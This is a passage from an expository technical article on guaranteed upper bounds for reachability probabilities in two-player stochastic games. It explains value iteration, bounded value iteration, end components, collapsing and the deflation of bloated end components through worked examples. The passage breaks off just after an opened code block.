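# Guaranteed upper bounds on reachability probabilities in two-player stochastic games: bounded value iteration and the deflation of end components

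## What does a stochastic game compute, and why is a lower bound not enough?

A stochastic game models a system whose moves from state to state depend on chance and on two players, one trying to reach certain states and the other trying to prevent this. Solving the game means finding the probability of reaching those states when both players play as well as they can. Engineers use such models when a controller has to work in surroundings that may be hostile or unpredictable. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) lists smart energy management, autonomous urban driving, robot motion planning and self-adaptive systems among the applications.

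Probabilistic model checkers, of which PRISM and Storm are the best known, take a model and a question, such as the highest probability with which an error can occur, and return a number. Most of them compute it by value iteration, which approaches the answer from below. Value iteration doesn't show how far the current value is from the answer, and for years the common tools decided when to stop by a rule of thumb that can give badly wrong results. Computing a second sequence of numbers that approaches from above solves this problem, because the true probability always lies between the two.

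### The game and its value

A stochastic game has a finite set of states, each belonging to one of two players, Maximizer or Minimizer. Every state has at least one available action, and the player who owns the current state chooses which to take. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability δ(s, a, s′). Some states are targets, which Maximizer tries to reach and Minimizer tries to keep play from reaching. What happens after play reaches a target doesn't matter, so by convention each target has a single action that leads back to itself. A sink is a state from which no path leads to a target.

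If only one player has choices to make, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP). If every state offers exactly one action, neither player has a choice and the game is a Markov chain.

A courier robot has to reach a depot, which is the target. It starts at h, a state that belongs to Maximizer, where it can take either a road or a corridor. The road leads to the depot with probability 0.6 and to a breakdown, which is a sink, with probability 0.4. The corridor leads to a gate g, which an adversary, Minimizer, controls. If Minimizer opens the gate, the robot reaches the depot with probability 0.9 and breaks down with probability 0.1. If Minimizer blocks it, the robot still reaches the depot with probability 0.4, breaks down with probability 0.1, and returns to h with probability 0.5.

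A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it may consult the whole history of play and may randomise. Once both players have fixed their strategies, no choices remain and the game turns into a Markov chain. For strategies σ of Maximizer and τ of Minimizer that look only at the current state, the chain moves from a Maximizer state s to s′ with probability Σ σ(s, a) · δ(s, a, s′), summed over the actions a, and Minimizer's states work the same way with τ. This induced chain assigns a definite probability to the event of reaching a target. For the courier, four pairs of simple strategies give these probabilities from h:

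| | Adversary always blocks | Adversary always opens |
|---|---|---|
| Robot always takes the road | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robot always takes the corridor | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Under corridor and block, half of all attempts lead back to the start, so the probability x of arriving satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.8.

The value V(s) of a state is the probability of reaching a target from s under optimal play on both sides:

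```
V(s) = sup_σ inf_τ P(reach a target from s under σ and τ)
     = inf_τ sup_σ P(reach a target from s under σ and τ)
```

In the first line Maximizer commits to a strategy and Minimizer responds with full knowledge of it. In the second Minimizer commits first. Moving second never hurts, and in many games it helps. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who sees the other's move first can always win. In the stochastic games described here the two lines are equal, which is called determinacy. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) takes this result from a theorem that Martin published in 1975. In the courier's table, the robot can guarantee 0.8 by announcing the corridor in advance, and the adversary can hold it to 0.8 by announcing the block, so V(h) = 0.8. A player's guarantee therefore does not depend on keeping the strategy secret.

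For reachability, each player has an optimal strategy that picks one action in each state, without memory or randomisation. That leaves finitely many strategies to consider, but a player who owns 100 states with two actions each has 2^100 of them, about 10^30, which is far too many to try.

The target in a stochastic game can be a good or a bad outcome. In a model of a cloud system that Eisentraut and colleagues used in their experiments, the target is the successful deployment of a web application on one of several virtual machines. Maximizer is the controller, and hardware failures can prevent deployment. In a model of a Mars rover's resource arbiter, the target is an error, and the aim is to find its worst-case probability. A third model describes households that share an energy-management scheme. Its target is a household's deviation from the scheme, and the designers want the highest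 probability of this to stay below 0.01. The mathematics is the same whether Maximizer is the system or its adversary, but the practical consequences of a computational error differ. When the target is an accident, an estimate that is too low makes the system look safer than it is.

### Value iteration from below

The values of neighbouring states depend on one another through a system known as the Bellman equations:

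```
V(s) = 1                      if s is a target
V(s) = 0                      if s is a sink
V(s) = max over a of V(s, a)  if s belongs to Maximizer
V(s) = min over a of V(s, a)  if s belongs to Minimizer

where V(s, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over the successors s′
```

For the courier, the equations are V(h) = max(0.6, V(g)) and V(g) = min(0.4 + 0.5 · V(h), 0.9), and the only solution is 0.8 for both states. Some games have several solutions. V is always the least one, which gives each state only the probability that comes from paths reaching a target.

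Given V, Minimizer can play optimally by choosing any action with the lowest value, but Maximizer can't always choose any action with the highest value. Suppose two Maximizer states each offer an action "exit", which leads to the target, and an action "stay", which leads to the other state. Both states have value 1, and both actions attain the maximum in the Bellman equations, since Maximizer can still exit after staying once. However, a strategy that always stays reaches the target with probability 0. Eisentraut and colleagues give this example and solve the problem by searching backwards from the targets and having Maximizer choose, among the best actions, one that has some chance of moving closer to a target.

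The equations can be solved exactly by strategy iteration, which improves one player's strategy round by round, or by a quadratic program that encodes the whole game at once. The best proven bounds on the worst-case running times of these methods are exponential in the size of the game. Eisentraut and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm in 2022. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) cites a deterministic quasipolynomial-time result for turn-based games with long-run average payoffs, which can encode reachability games. Tools mostly use a much simpler method.

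Value iteration starts from the crudest safe estimate and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equations over and over. Call the estimate after n rounds L_n. At the start, L_0 is 1 on targets and 0 everywhere else. Each round, a Bellman update replaces the estimate of every state by the best average over its successors:

```
L_{n+1}(s) = max over a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) · L_n(s′)   if s belongs to Maximizer
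L_{n+1}(s) = min over a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) · L_n(s′)   if s belongs to Minimizer
```

L_n(s) is the probability of reaching a target within n steps when both players play optimally for that horizon. More steps can only help Maximizer, so the estimates never decrease as n grows, and they never exceed V. They converge to V, though often without ever equalling it.

In the courier game, the estimates for h are 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75 and so on, approaching 0.8. The estimate is 0.6 after both round 1 and round 2, and the road looks like the best action. The higher estimate at the gate affects h only from round 3. Someone who checked only h and stopped when its estimate didn't change would return 0.6 and send the robot down the wrong route.

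### When to stop

The tools improve somewhat on watching a single state by comparing all the estimates with the previous ones and stopping when none has changed by more than a small threshold. But estimates that hardly change can still be far from their limits. This can happen even in a Markov chain with a single undecided state.

Let state s return to itself with probability 0.98, move to the target with probability 0.01 and move to a sink with probability 0.01. The chain eventually leaves s, and the two exits are equally likely, so V(s) = 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. After n rounds, value iteration gives the estimate L_n(s) = 0.01 · (1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98^(n−1)) = 0.5 · (1 − 0.98^n). Suppose it stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.01 in a round. The estimate rises by exactly 0.01 in round 1 and by 0.0098 in round 2, so value iteration stops after round 2 and returns 0.0198, although the true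 value is 0.5.

In round n, the estimate rises by 0.01 · 0.98^(n−1) and is then 0.5 · 0.98^n below the true value, so the remaining error is always 49 times the last change. For a self-loop of probability p, with the remainder split in any way between target and sink, this factor is p / (1 − p). A loop of 0.9999 therefore gives a factor of 9,999. A smaller stopping threshold reduces the error but doesn't change the factor, and in a model with thousands of interlocking loops nobody can determine the factor by inspection.

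Some tools measure the change relative to the size of the estimate, which guards against stopping while the estimate is still tiny. On this chain, a relative threshold of 0.01 delays the stop until round 56, when the estimate is 0.339. This is closer to the true value of one half, but still 16 percentage points too low.

The missing information is an estimate from the other side. Start a second sequence U_n at 1 for every state except the sinks, where it is 0, and apply the same Bellman update. For the chain this gives U_n(s) = 0.5 · (1 + 0.98^n). The difference between the two is then U_n − L_n = 0.98^n, and it can be followed round by round:

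| Round n | Lower bound L | Last change in L | Upper bound U | Gap U − L | True error of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.4900 |
| 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0098 | 0.9802 | 0.9604 | 0.4802 |
| 56 | 0.3387 | 0.0033 | 0.6613 | 0.3226 | 0.1613 |
| 228 | 0.4950 | 0.0001 | 0.5050 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |

The usual rule stops in round 2, when the lower bound is 0.0198 and the upper bound is 0.9802. The gap between them is 0.9604, so almost nothing is known about the probability at that point. The gap takes 228 rounds to fall below 0.01.

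Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, proved that the lower sequence gives the probability of reaching the target within n steps and the upper sequence gives the probability of not falling into a sink within n steps. In a Markov chain, the gap between them is the probability that the chain has reached neither the target nor a sink after n steps. Here, that is the probability that the chain is still in s, which is 0.98^n.

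Guaranteed lower and upper bounds can take many rounds to converge, and they take longer when the loop is more probable. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) uses this same chain as an example and counts 682 rounds for a precision of one in a million (the formula 0.98^n gives 684).

### Wrong answers from real tools

Haddad and Monmege built a family of Markov chains to defeat the usual stopping rule. Play starts in the middle of a line of states, with a target at one end and a sink at the other. To reach either end from the middle, a fair coin has to fall the same way n times in a row, and any miss sends play back to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of ending at the target is one half. Value iteration gives the middle state a value of 0 for the first n − 1 rounds, and only 1/2^n after round n.

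They ran PRISM on the chain with n = 10 and a threshold of 0.001. Under the absolute rule, it stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.000977, which is 1/1024. The last change was also 1/1024, just under the threshold. Under the relative rule, it stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198. Both times it reported convergence. Their prototype, which computes both sequences, ran for 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

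Later experiments found the same failure in other programs and at finer thresholds. In 2017, Baier, Klein and colleagues tried three model checkers on a 41-state example from this family in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, and all three failed. MRMC returned 0 and PRISM about 0.1943, where the answer is 0.5. Eisentraut and colleagues benchmarked the family under the name "hm". In one run with 41 states and a precision of one in a million, PRISM's explicit engine reported 0.35 without a warning, where the true probability is 0.9. PRISM's hybrid engine and Storm, both run without guarantees, also returned wrong results on the model.

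The model "hm" was built by hand to cause trouble, so real systems may not behave like it. Most of the other models in the same benchmark caused no trouble, and Eisentraut and colleagues mark wrong results only for "hm". But Baier and colleagues found inaccuracies in standard benchmarks too, so the risk is not limited to artificial examples. The errors come from a process that usually falls back to where it was and only rarely makes progress. Such processes are common in engineering, for example in a protocol that retries after every failure. More seriously, a user cannot tell the good runs from the bad ones, because the output looks the same in both.

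Value iteration can give the exact answer without an upper bound if it runs for enough rounds. The true values are fractions whose denominators cannot exceed a certain size, so eventually only one candidate fraction lies near the estimate, and rounding to it gives the true value. Haddad and Monmege quote the number of rounds that earlier work announced for MDPs as γ², with γ = d^(4M), where d is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities and M is the number of transitions. The one-state chain above has d = 100 and, counting the loops at the target and the sink, M = 5, so it would need 10^80 rounds to find a probability that is easy to compute by hand. Haddad and Monmege's improved bound is much smaller but still exponential in the number of states.

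The usual stopping rule is nonetheless still the default in PRISM. According to the current manual page, *Solution methods and options*, PRISM solves MDPs by value iteration unless told otherwise, and stops when successive estimates differ by less than one in a million in relative terms. The two-sided method is available as an option called interval iteration, which the manual recommends for avoiding "possible problems with premature convergence". By default, PRISM also gives up with an error after 10,000 rounds, fewer than the 10,548 that Haddad and Monmege's prototype needed.

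### Bounded value iteration

The two-sided method also goes by the name bounded value iteration. Kelmendi and colleagues write it as a loop that keeps both estimates for every state and stops when they are close at the initial state s0. In slightly simplified form:

```
BVI(precision ε > 0)
    for every state s:   L(s) := 0,  U(s) := 1
    for every target s:  L(s) := 1
    for every sink s:    U(s) := 0
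    repeat
        UPDATE(L, U)
    until U(s0) − L(s0) < ε
```

In the plain version, UPDATE performs one Bellman update on L and one on U. The sinks must be found before the loop starts. All successors of a sink are sinks, so if their upper bounds began at 1, every update would average ones and return 1 again. The sinks are the states that a backward search from the targets does not reach. This search uses only the graph, not the probabilities.

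The Bellman update preserves order, because raising the estimates of some successors can never lower an average, a maximum or a minimum. An L that starts below V therefore stays below it, and a U that starts above V stays above it. Once U(s0) − L(s0) < ε, V(s0) lies in an interval shorter than ε, whatever the model and however slowly the estimates were changing, so the midpoint is off by less than ε/2. A user can also stop the loop early and still have a correct, if wider, interval.

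In the courier game, the upper bounds for h in rounds 0 to 5 are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and the lower bounds are 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.75. After five rounds, the value must therefore lie between 0.75 and 0.85. The lower bound at the gate reaches 0.7 in round 2. Since the road is worth only 0.6, this proves that the corridor is the better action long before the exact value is clear.

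The stopping test guarantees the result if the loop stops, but it does not guarantee that the loop will stop. L always converges to V, so the loop ends for every ε only if U(s0) also converges to V(s0). This happens in the courier game and the one-state chain because neither player can keep play away from the target and the sink forever. Many other games contain end components, which are sets of states in which play can circulate forever. There the upper bound can stay at 1 while the true value is far lower, in which case both bounds remain correct but never meet. The difficulty is making U converge, since the rest of the method is ordinary value iteration run twice.

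## Why does the simple upper bound get stuck?

Under optimal play, U_n(s) is the probability of avoiding the sinks for n steps. Its limit therefore also includes the probability of staying forever in an end component without reaching a target, which V excludes.

### End components

Formally, an end component is a non-empty set T of states for which there is a non-empty set B of actions, all belonging to states of T, such that:

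1. No action in B can leave T. Every successor that it reaches with positive probability lies in T.
2. Every state of T has a path to every state of T that stays in T and uses only actions in B.

An action available in a state of T is an exit if it leaves T with positive probability. The definition of an end component does not depend on which player owns each state, so a game has the same end components as the MDP in which one player owns every state.

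The set {h, g} in the courier game is not an end component. The corridor leads from h to the gate with certainty, but both of Minimizer's actions at the gate may lead out of the set. The state with the 0.98 loop isn't one either, because its only action may leave it. A robot that can drive back and forth between two rooms does have an end component, and so does any system that can wait in place. Each target is an end component by itself, and the sinks, if there are any, contain at least one. These cause no trouble, because the algorithm fixes the bounds at 1 for targets and 0 for sinks before it starts.

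Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, recall a classical theorem that, under any strategy, play in an MDP eventually stays inside one end component forever with probability 1. The same holds for a game, because the definition of an end component doesn't depend on which player owns each state. So if the only end components are targets and sinks, play reaches one or the other with probability 1.

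If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, because none of their actions can leave the union and a path from one to the other can pass through the shared state. Every state therefore lies in at most one maximal end component, meaning one that no larger end component contains, so there are at most as many maximal end components as states. For example, if each of 20 states has actions that lead with certainty to each of the others, every subset of two or more states is an end component. There are more than a million of these, but only one is maximal.

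The classical way to find the maximal end components uses strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states that can all reach one another:

```
repeat
    find the strongly connected components of the graph
    delete every action that may leave its component
    delete every state with no action left, and every action that may lead to it
until a round deletes nothing
return the components that remain
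```

The deletions are safe because an end component is strongly connected, so it lies inside a single strongly connected component and cannot use an action that may leave that component. Each round except the last deletes at least one action, so the running time is polynomial. Like the search for sinks, the procedure uses only the graph, not the probabilities. In the courier game it starts with the component {h, g} and deletes the road and both gate actions, then g, the corridor and finally h, which leaves only the depot and the breakdown.

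*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) gives a faster method whose running time is quadratic in the number of states, and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives one with near-linear expected time. Better worst-case bounds don't always help in practice. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the classical procedure beat newer algorithms with better bounds when all of them ran on compressed representations of the model. The variant in *INTERLEAVE* has the same worst-case bound as the classical procedure but deletes useless actions earlier, while it is still looking for the strongly connected components. With a limit of 240 seconds per model, it solved 19 more of 368 benchmark models than the classical procedure, and it was 3.81 times as fast on average on the 149 that both solved.

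### A two-state example

Kelmendi and colleagues show the problem on an MDP with two undecided states, s and t, both belonging to Maximizer. The only action from s leads to t. From t, Maximizer can return to s or take action c, which leads to the target, a sink or back to t, each with probability 1/3.

The sensible plan is to take c until it leads somewhere else. The probability x of success then satisfies x = 1/3 + x/3, so V(s) = V(t) = 1/2. Going back to s gains nothing. But {s, t} is an end component, because the moves from s to t and from t to s keep play inside it. The updates for the upper bound are:

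```
U_{n+1}(s) = U_n(t)
U_{n+1}(t) = max( U_n(s), 1/3 + 1/3 · U_n(t) )
```

The upper bounds for s and t both start at 1. In the first round, action c gives t the estimate 2/3, while returning to s gives 1, so the maximum is 1. The bound for s is a copy of the bound for t, so it also stays at 1. Every later round repeats this calculation. The two bounds stay at 1 only because each depends on the other, and the 2/3 from c, the only action that can leave this pair of states, is never the maximum. Meanwhile the lower bound for t rises through 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27 towards 1/2. The gap never falls below 1/2, so bounded value iteration runs forever for any ε below 1/2.

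The upper bound gets stuck because the Bellman equations have more than one solution, not because of rounding errors or slow convergence. Assigning both states the same value m solves the equations whenever m = max(m, 1/3 + m/3), which holds for every m from 1/2 to 1. Value iteration from below converges to the smallest solution, and value iteration from above converges to the largest. If the upper bounds started at 0.9, they would stay at 0.9.

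Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues point out in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) that the same thing happens in every end component, apart from the sinks, of an MDP in which Maximizer owns the states. Each state of the component has an action whose successors all lie in the component. If these successors all have the bound 1, their average is 1, so the maximum over the actions is again 1.

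### Collapsing

For MDPs, the remedy is to collapse each maximal end component, replacing its states by a single state z that keeps only the exits. In the example, z has the single action c, which leads to the target, to the sink and back to z with probability 1/3 each. Both sequences now use the same update, x := 1/3 + x/3:

| Round | Lower bound L(z) | Upper bound U(z) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
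| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 13/27 | 14/27 | 1/27 |

The gap after n rounds is 1/3^n, so 13 rounds are enough for a precision of one in a million.

In general, collapsing a maximal end component T changes the model as follows:

```
replace all states of T by one new state z
actions of z:   every exit from T, and an action "remain" that leads to a sink
δ(x, a, z)  =   Σ δ(x, a, s′) over s′ in T,  for every state x outside T
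δ(z, a, z)  =   Σ δ(s, a, s′) over s′ in T,  where s is the state that had exit a
```

The remain action comes from the 2024 paper by Brázdil and colleagues. It represents staying in T forever, which has value 0 because it never reaches a target. It also ensures that z has an action when T has no exits.

The states of T can be collapsed into one because they all have the same value. Maximizer can get from any state of T to any other with probability 1 using only staying actions, so it can use any state's exits. Brázdil and colleagues prove that collapsing leaves the value of every state unchanged. Once all maximal end components have been collapsed, the only end components left are targets and sinks, since any new one would unfold into an end component of the original model larger than a maximal one. Every play then ends at a target or a sink, so the bounds converge to the same value.

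A strategy for the collapsed model must be translated back to the original model. For a player at s, "take c at z" means "go to t, then take c". Choosing the action with the highest upper bound in the original model would be a mistake, because at t that action returns to s, and a Maximizer who always returns never reaches the target. Upper bounds can mislead in this way even without end components. Suppose a state has one action with value exactly 1/2 and another that leads to a sink with probability 0.01 and otherwise back to the state. The second action has value 0, but its upper bound after k updates is 0.99^k. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm stops as soon as this bound drops below 0.51, when it is still above 1/2. The 2024 paper gives a general version of this example and notes that a strategy should follow the lower bounds instead.

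The upper sequence predates the remedy. Eisentraut and colleagues trace it to bounded real-time dynamic programming, a planning method that McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon published in 2005. It was limited to MDPs where play reaches the target or a sink with probability 1 under every strategy, which rules out the end components that make the upper sequence get stuck. Other planning methods relied on similar assumptions or on discounting, which gives less weight to reaching the target later. Earlier work had also merged end components, but for other purposes, such as speeding up the computation of lower bounds.

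Haddad and Monmege and, independently, Brázdil and colleagues combined the two ideas, which gave the first general stopping rule for MDPs. Haddad and Monmege collapse the end components of the whole model before iterating. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues does not need to build the whole model. It simulates plays that follow the highest upper bounds, and these plays tend to get caught in end components because the bounds there remain too high. When a play grows too long, the algorithm collapses any maximal end components among the states it has explored and starts a new play.

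### End components with two players

Collapsing relies on Maximizer's ability to move freely inside the component. In a game, Minimizer may own some of the states and can prevent that. Eisentraut and colleagues show the consequences in a game with three undecided states. State p belongs to Minimizer, who can move to q or r. States q and r belong to Maximizer, who can return to p or leave from either one. Suppose leaving from q reaches the target with probability 0.3 and a sink otherwise, and leaving from r reaches the target with probability 0.6.

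Minimizer always moves from p to q. Maximizer can go back and forth between q and p but will never reach r this way, so the best it can do is leave from q. Hence V(p) = V(q) = 0.3 and V(r) = 0.6. The upper bounds of all three states remain at 1, as in the MDP. But merging the three states would let Maximizer use the better exit from any of them, and p and q would wrongly receive the value 0.6.

Merging only p and q would be correct here, but it depends on knowing that 0.3 is less than 0.6. In a larger game, the exits lead to states whose values the algorithm is still approximating, and if two exits have the same value, the algorithm may never determine from its bounds how they compare. Collapsing does work in games where each end component belongs to a single player, which Ujma treated in a 2015 thesis.

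The values of the exits determine whether an end component blocks the upper bound. Each player has a best exit:

```
bestExit_Max(T) = highest V(s, a) among Maximizer's exits from T   (0 if there are none)
bestExit_Min(T) = lowest V(s, a) among Minimizer's exits from T    (1 if there are none)
```

Setting bestExit_Max(T) to 0 makes sense when Maximizer has no exits, because Minimizer can then keep play in T forever. More generally, if an end component T contains no targets, none of its states has a value above bestExit_Max(T). Minimizer can always choose actions that stay in T, so play either remains there forever, which has value 0, or leaves through one of Maximizer's exits.

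An end component is bloated if bestExit_Min(T) > bestExit_Max(T), so that every exit Minimizer has is worth strictly more than the best that Maximizer can get by leaving. The three-state game has three end components, and two of them are bloated:

| End component | Maximizer's best exit | Minimizer's best exit | Bloated |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, r} | 0.6, leaving from r | 1, since there is none | yes |
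| {p, q} | 0.3, leaving from q | 0.6, moving to r | yes |
| {p, r} | 0.6, leaving from r | 0.3, moving to q | no |

In an MDP where Maximizer controls every state, bestExit_Min is always 1, so every end component without a target is bloated unless Maximizer has an exit with value exactly 1.

The upper bound of a bloated component can also get stuck below 1. Suppose Minimizer owns a single state with two actions. One loops back to the state, and the other leads to the target or a sink with probability 1/2 each. The value is 0 because Minimizer can loop forever and avoid the target. The upper bound falls from 1 to min(1, 1/2) = 1/2 in the first round and stays there, because the loop's estimated value is now also 1/2. The Bellman update uses the current estimate of the next state's value and does not account for endless looping being worth 0.

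### Why the equations have many solutions

Suppose every state of a bloated component has the same estimate m, where m lies between the component's two best exits. In a Maximizer state, staying gives m and leaving gives at most bestExit_Max, so staying looks at least as good. In a Minimizer state, leaving gives at least bestExit_Min, so staying again looks at least as good. Neither player's update changes the estimates, so m seems to solve the Bellman equations on the whole component.

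Kelmendi and colleagues stated in a 2018 lemma that, for every such m, the equations have a solution that equals m throughout the component. The lemma was wrong, and Eisentraut and colleagues corrected it in 2022. The error lies in the value of the exits. An exit needs only one successor outside the component, and if others lie inside it, raising the estimates there also raises the exit's estimated value.

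The counterexample changes the exits of the three-state game. Leaving from r now reaches the target with probability 1/2 and a sink otherwise. Leaving from q reaches the target or r, each with probability 1/2. So V(r) = 1/2 and V(q) = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4, and Minimizer moves from p to r. Maximizer's best exit from {p, q, r} is worth 3/4. But if all three states have the estimate 3/4, the exit from q is worth 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 7/8, so the next update changes q's estimate. Assigning 3/4 to all three states is therefore not a solution.

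A solution close to it has 3/4 at p and r and 7/8 at q. This fits the corrected lemma, which applies when T contains no targets or sinks, where the bounds are fixed. Under the lemma, for every m from bestExit_Max(T) to bestExit_Min(T), the equations have a solution that is at least m on all of T and equal to m in at least one state. In the counterexample, every m from 1/2 to 1 gives a solution, with m at p and r and (1 + m)/2 at q.

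The proof constructs the solution from an altered game. Every Maximizer state in T gets an extra action that reaches the target with probability m and a sink otherwise. If T contains an end component of only Minimizer states, those states get this action instead of their own. Let U be the value of the altered game. Maximizer states in T then have value at least m, and Minimizer cannot bring the other states of T below m, because its exits from T have value at least m and staying in T leads to states with value at least m.

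U also solves the equations of the original game. If a Maximizer state's value comes from the extra action, that value is exactly m. Its staying actions are worth at least m, because every state in T is, and at most m, because otherwise the state would be worth more. The state's equation therefore still holds without the extra action. A similar argument works for the Minimizer states. Finally, some state in T must have value exactly m, because otherwise no state's value would come from the extra action, and the original game would have states in T worth more than Maximizer's best exit.

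A bloated component allows two choices of m, which give two different solutions. The upper sequence always converges to the largest solution. If W is any solution, then U_0 ≥ W, and the Bellman update preserves order, so U_n ≥ W in every round. V is the smallest solution, so when there are several solutions, the upper bound stays above V in at least one state. The bound at the initial state may still be unaffected if it doesn't depend on the bloated component.

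### Harmless end components

Some end components don't stop the upper bound from converging. In the example with exits worth 0.3 and 0.6, Minimizer could have a third action at p that reaches the target with probability 0.2 and a sink otherwise. The set {p, q, r} would still be an end component, but Minimizer would now also want to leave. The upper bound at p drops to 0.2 in round 1. In round 2, the upper bound for returning to p is only 0.2, so the bounds at q and r drop to 0.3 and 0.6. All three bounds are then exact. The component is not bloated because Minimizer's best exit is worth 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 of Maximizer's best exit.

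Kelmendi and colleagues draw a similar component in which Maximizer can leave to a state worth 0.8 and Minimizer to a state worth 0.3. If either player stayed, the opponent could leave on terms better for itself, so both players leave. This can't happen in an MDP, because there is no opponent who could leave the component.

### Why nothing else blocks the bound

Eisentraut and colleagues prove that if a game has no bloated end components outside the targets and sinks, the simple upper bound converges to V in every state. They do so by examining the states where the remaining gap between the bound and V is largest.

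The argument is easiest to see in a Markov chain. Let U* be the limit of the upper bounds and D(s) = U*(s) − V(s) the gap that remains at s. Outside the targets and sinks, U*(s) and V(s) are both averages over the successors of s, so D(s) is too. Suppose the largest gap d is positive and occurs at s. An average of numbers no larger than d can equal d only if all of them do, so every successor of s has gap d, and so does every state reachable from s. Targets have gap 0, so s cannot reach one. That makes s a sink, but sinks also have gap 0, which contradicts d > 0. Hence d = 0. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025) calls the principle maximality inheritance and traces it to a classical theorem on Markov chains. The argument needs a finite number of states, since infinitely many gaps may have no largest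 one.

In a game, the players' choices complicate the proof, because the action that determines U* at a state may differ from the one that determines V. A shortened version of the 2022 proof handles this as follows.

1. Suppose the largest gap d is positive, and let X be the set of all states that have it. X contains no targets or sinks.
2. For an action a at a state s of X, the difference U*(s, a) − V(s, a) is the average gap of the successors. If a may leave X, at least one successor has a smaller gap, so this difference is less than d.
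3. Suppose a may leave X and s belongs to Maximizer. Then U*(s, a) < V(s, a) + d ≤ V(s) + d = U*(s), so a is not an action that attains the upper bound. If s belongs to Minimizer, then V(s, a) > U*(s, a) − d ≥ U*(s) − d = V(s), so a is not optimal for Minimizer.
4. In each state of X, keep only the actions with the highest U* for Maximizer and only those with the lowest V for Minimizer. By step 3, none of them can leave X. Since X is finite, it contains a set Z that the kept actions never leave and in which they connect every state to every other. Z is an end component.
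5. All successors of a kept action have the gap d. An action that attains U* at a Maximizer state therefore also attains V there, so V(s) is the average of V over the successors for every kept action in Z. By the same reasoning as in the Markov chain, a state of Z with the highest V passes this value on to all the others. V has a single value v on Z.
6. Minimizer's exits from Z are not among the kept actions, so each is worth more than v. If there are none, the best exit counts as 1, which is also more than v because v = U* − d. Maximizer's exits are worth at most v, since V is the maximum over all its actions. Hence bestExit_Min(Z) > v ≥ bestExit_Max(Z), and Z is bloated.

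A positive gap therefore implies a bloated end component, and a game without one has no gap.

In the three-state game with exits worth 0.3 and 0.6, the upper bounds are all 1, so the gaps are 0.7 at p and q and 0.4 at r, and X is {p, q}. The kept actions are Minimizer's move from p to q and Maximizer's return from q to p, so Z is also {p, q}, with v = 0.3. In other games X can be larger than Z. For example, another state that led to p with certainty would also have a gap of 0.7 and belong to X, but it would not be in Z because play could not circulate through it.

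All states in the component that the proof finds have the same value, which equals the value of Maximizer's best exit. Not every bloated component has this property. A component that does is called simple, and deflation lowers the upper bound there without changing the graph.

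## How does deflation bring the upper bound down?

Deflating an end component means lowering the upper bound of each of its states to the current upper bound of Maximizer's best exit. The difficulty lies in choosing the components, because the right choice depends on values that the algorithm is still computing. The three-state game from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand:

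| State | Owner | Actions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Minimizer | move to q, or move to r | 0.3 |
| q | Maximizer | return to p, or leave and reach the target with probability 0.3 (otherwise a sink) | 0.3 |
| r | Maximizer | return to p, or leave and reach the target with probability 0.6 (otherwise a sink) | 0.6 |

### Which states can be merged?

As the previous section showed, merging all three states would wrongly give p and q the value 0.6. Running the algorithm for longer can't fix this, because the merge changes the game it solves. Both bounds converge to 0.6, so the lower bound ends up above V(p), and the output looks precise even though it is wrong.

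Merging only p and q gives the right values if the merge also deletes Minimizer's move from p to r. The merged state belongs to Maximizer, who could otherwise take that move and collect 0.6. In the general definition by Kelmendi and colleagues, the merged state therefore keeps Maximizer's exits and drops Minimizer's. If Maximizer has no exits, the merged state keeps only the actions that stay inside it and becomes a sink.

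Now let the exits have arbitrary values, α for leaving from q and β for leaving from r. Eisentraut and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Values of p, q and r | Correct merge | Action to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| α < β | α, α, β | p with q | p's move to r |
| α > β | β, α, β | p with r | p's move to q |
| α = β | all equal | either of the above, or all three states | as above, or none |

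The graph is the same in all three cases, so the graph alone isn't enough to pick the right merge. If α and β differ, the upper bound on one exit eventually drops below the lower bound on the other, and the right merge is then known. If they are equal, every merge in the last row is correct, but it may never be possible to tell this from the bounds.

The graph is enough when a single player owns all the states of each end component. Ujma (2015) proved in *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime* that merging preserves every value in such games. A Maximizer end component keeps its exits, as in an MDP, and becomes a sink if it has none. A Minimizer end component without a target becomes a sink even if it has exits, because Minimizer can stay there forever. The three-state game is outside this class, since {p, q} and {p, r} each contain one state of each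 player. Ujma left the case of arbitrary stochastic games open.

### Deflating the whole maximal end component

In an end component without targets, no state has a higher value than Maximizer's best exit. That exit's current upper bound is at least its value, so it is also a correct upper bound for every state of the component. An obvious way to use this is to find the maximal end components once, as for MDPs, and lower the upper bounds in each of them after every round of Bellman updates.

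In the three-state game, the best exit from {p, q, r} has the upper bound 0.6, so all three upper bounds drop from 1 to 0.6. The next Bellman updates are:

```
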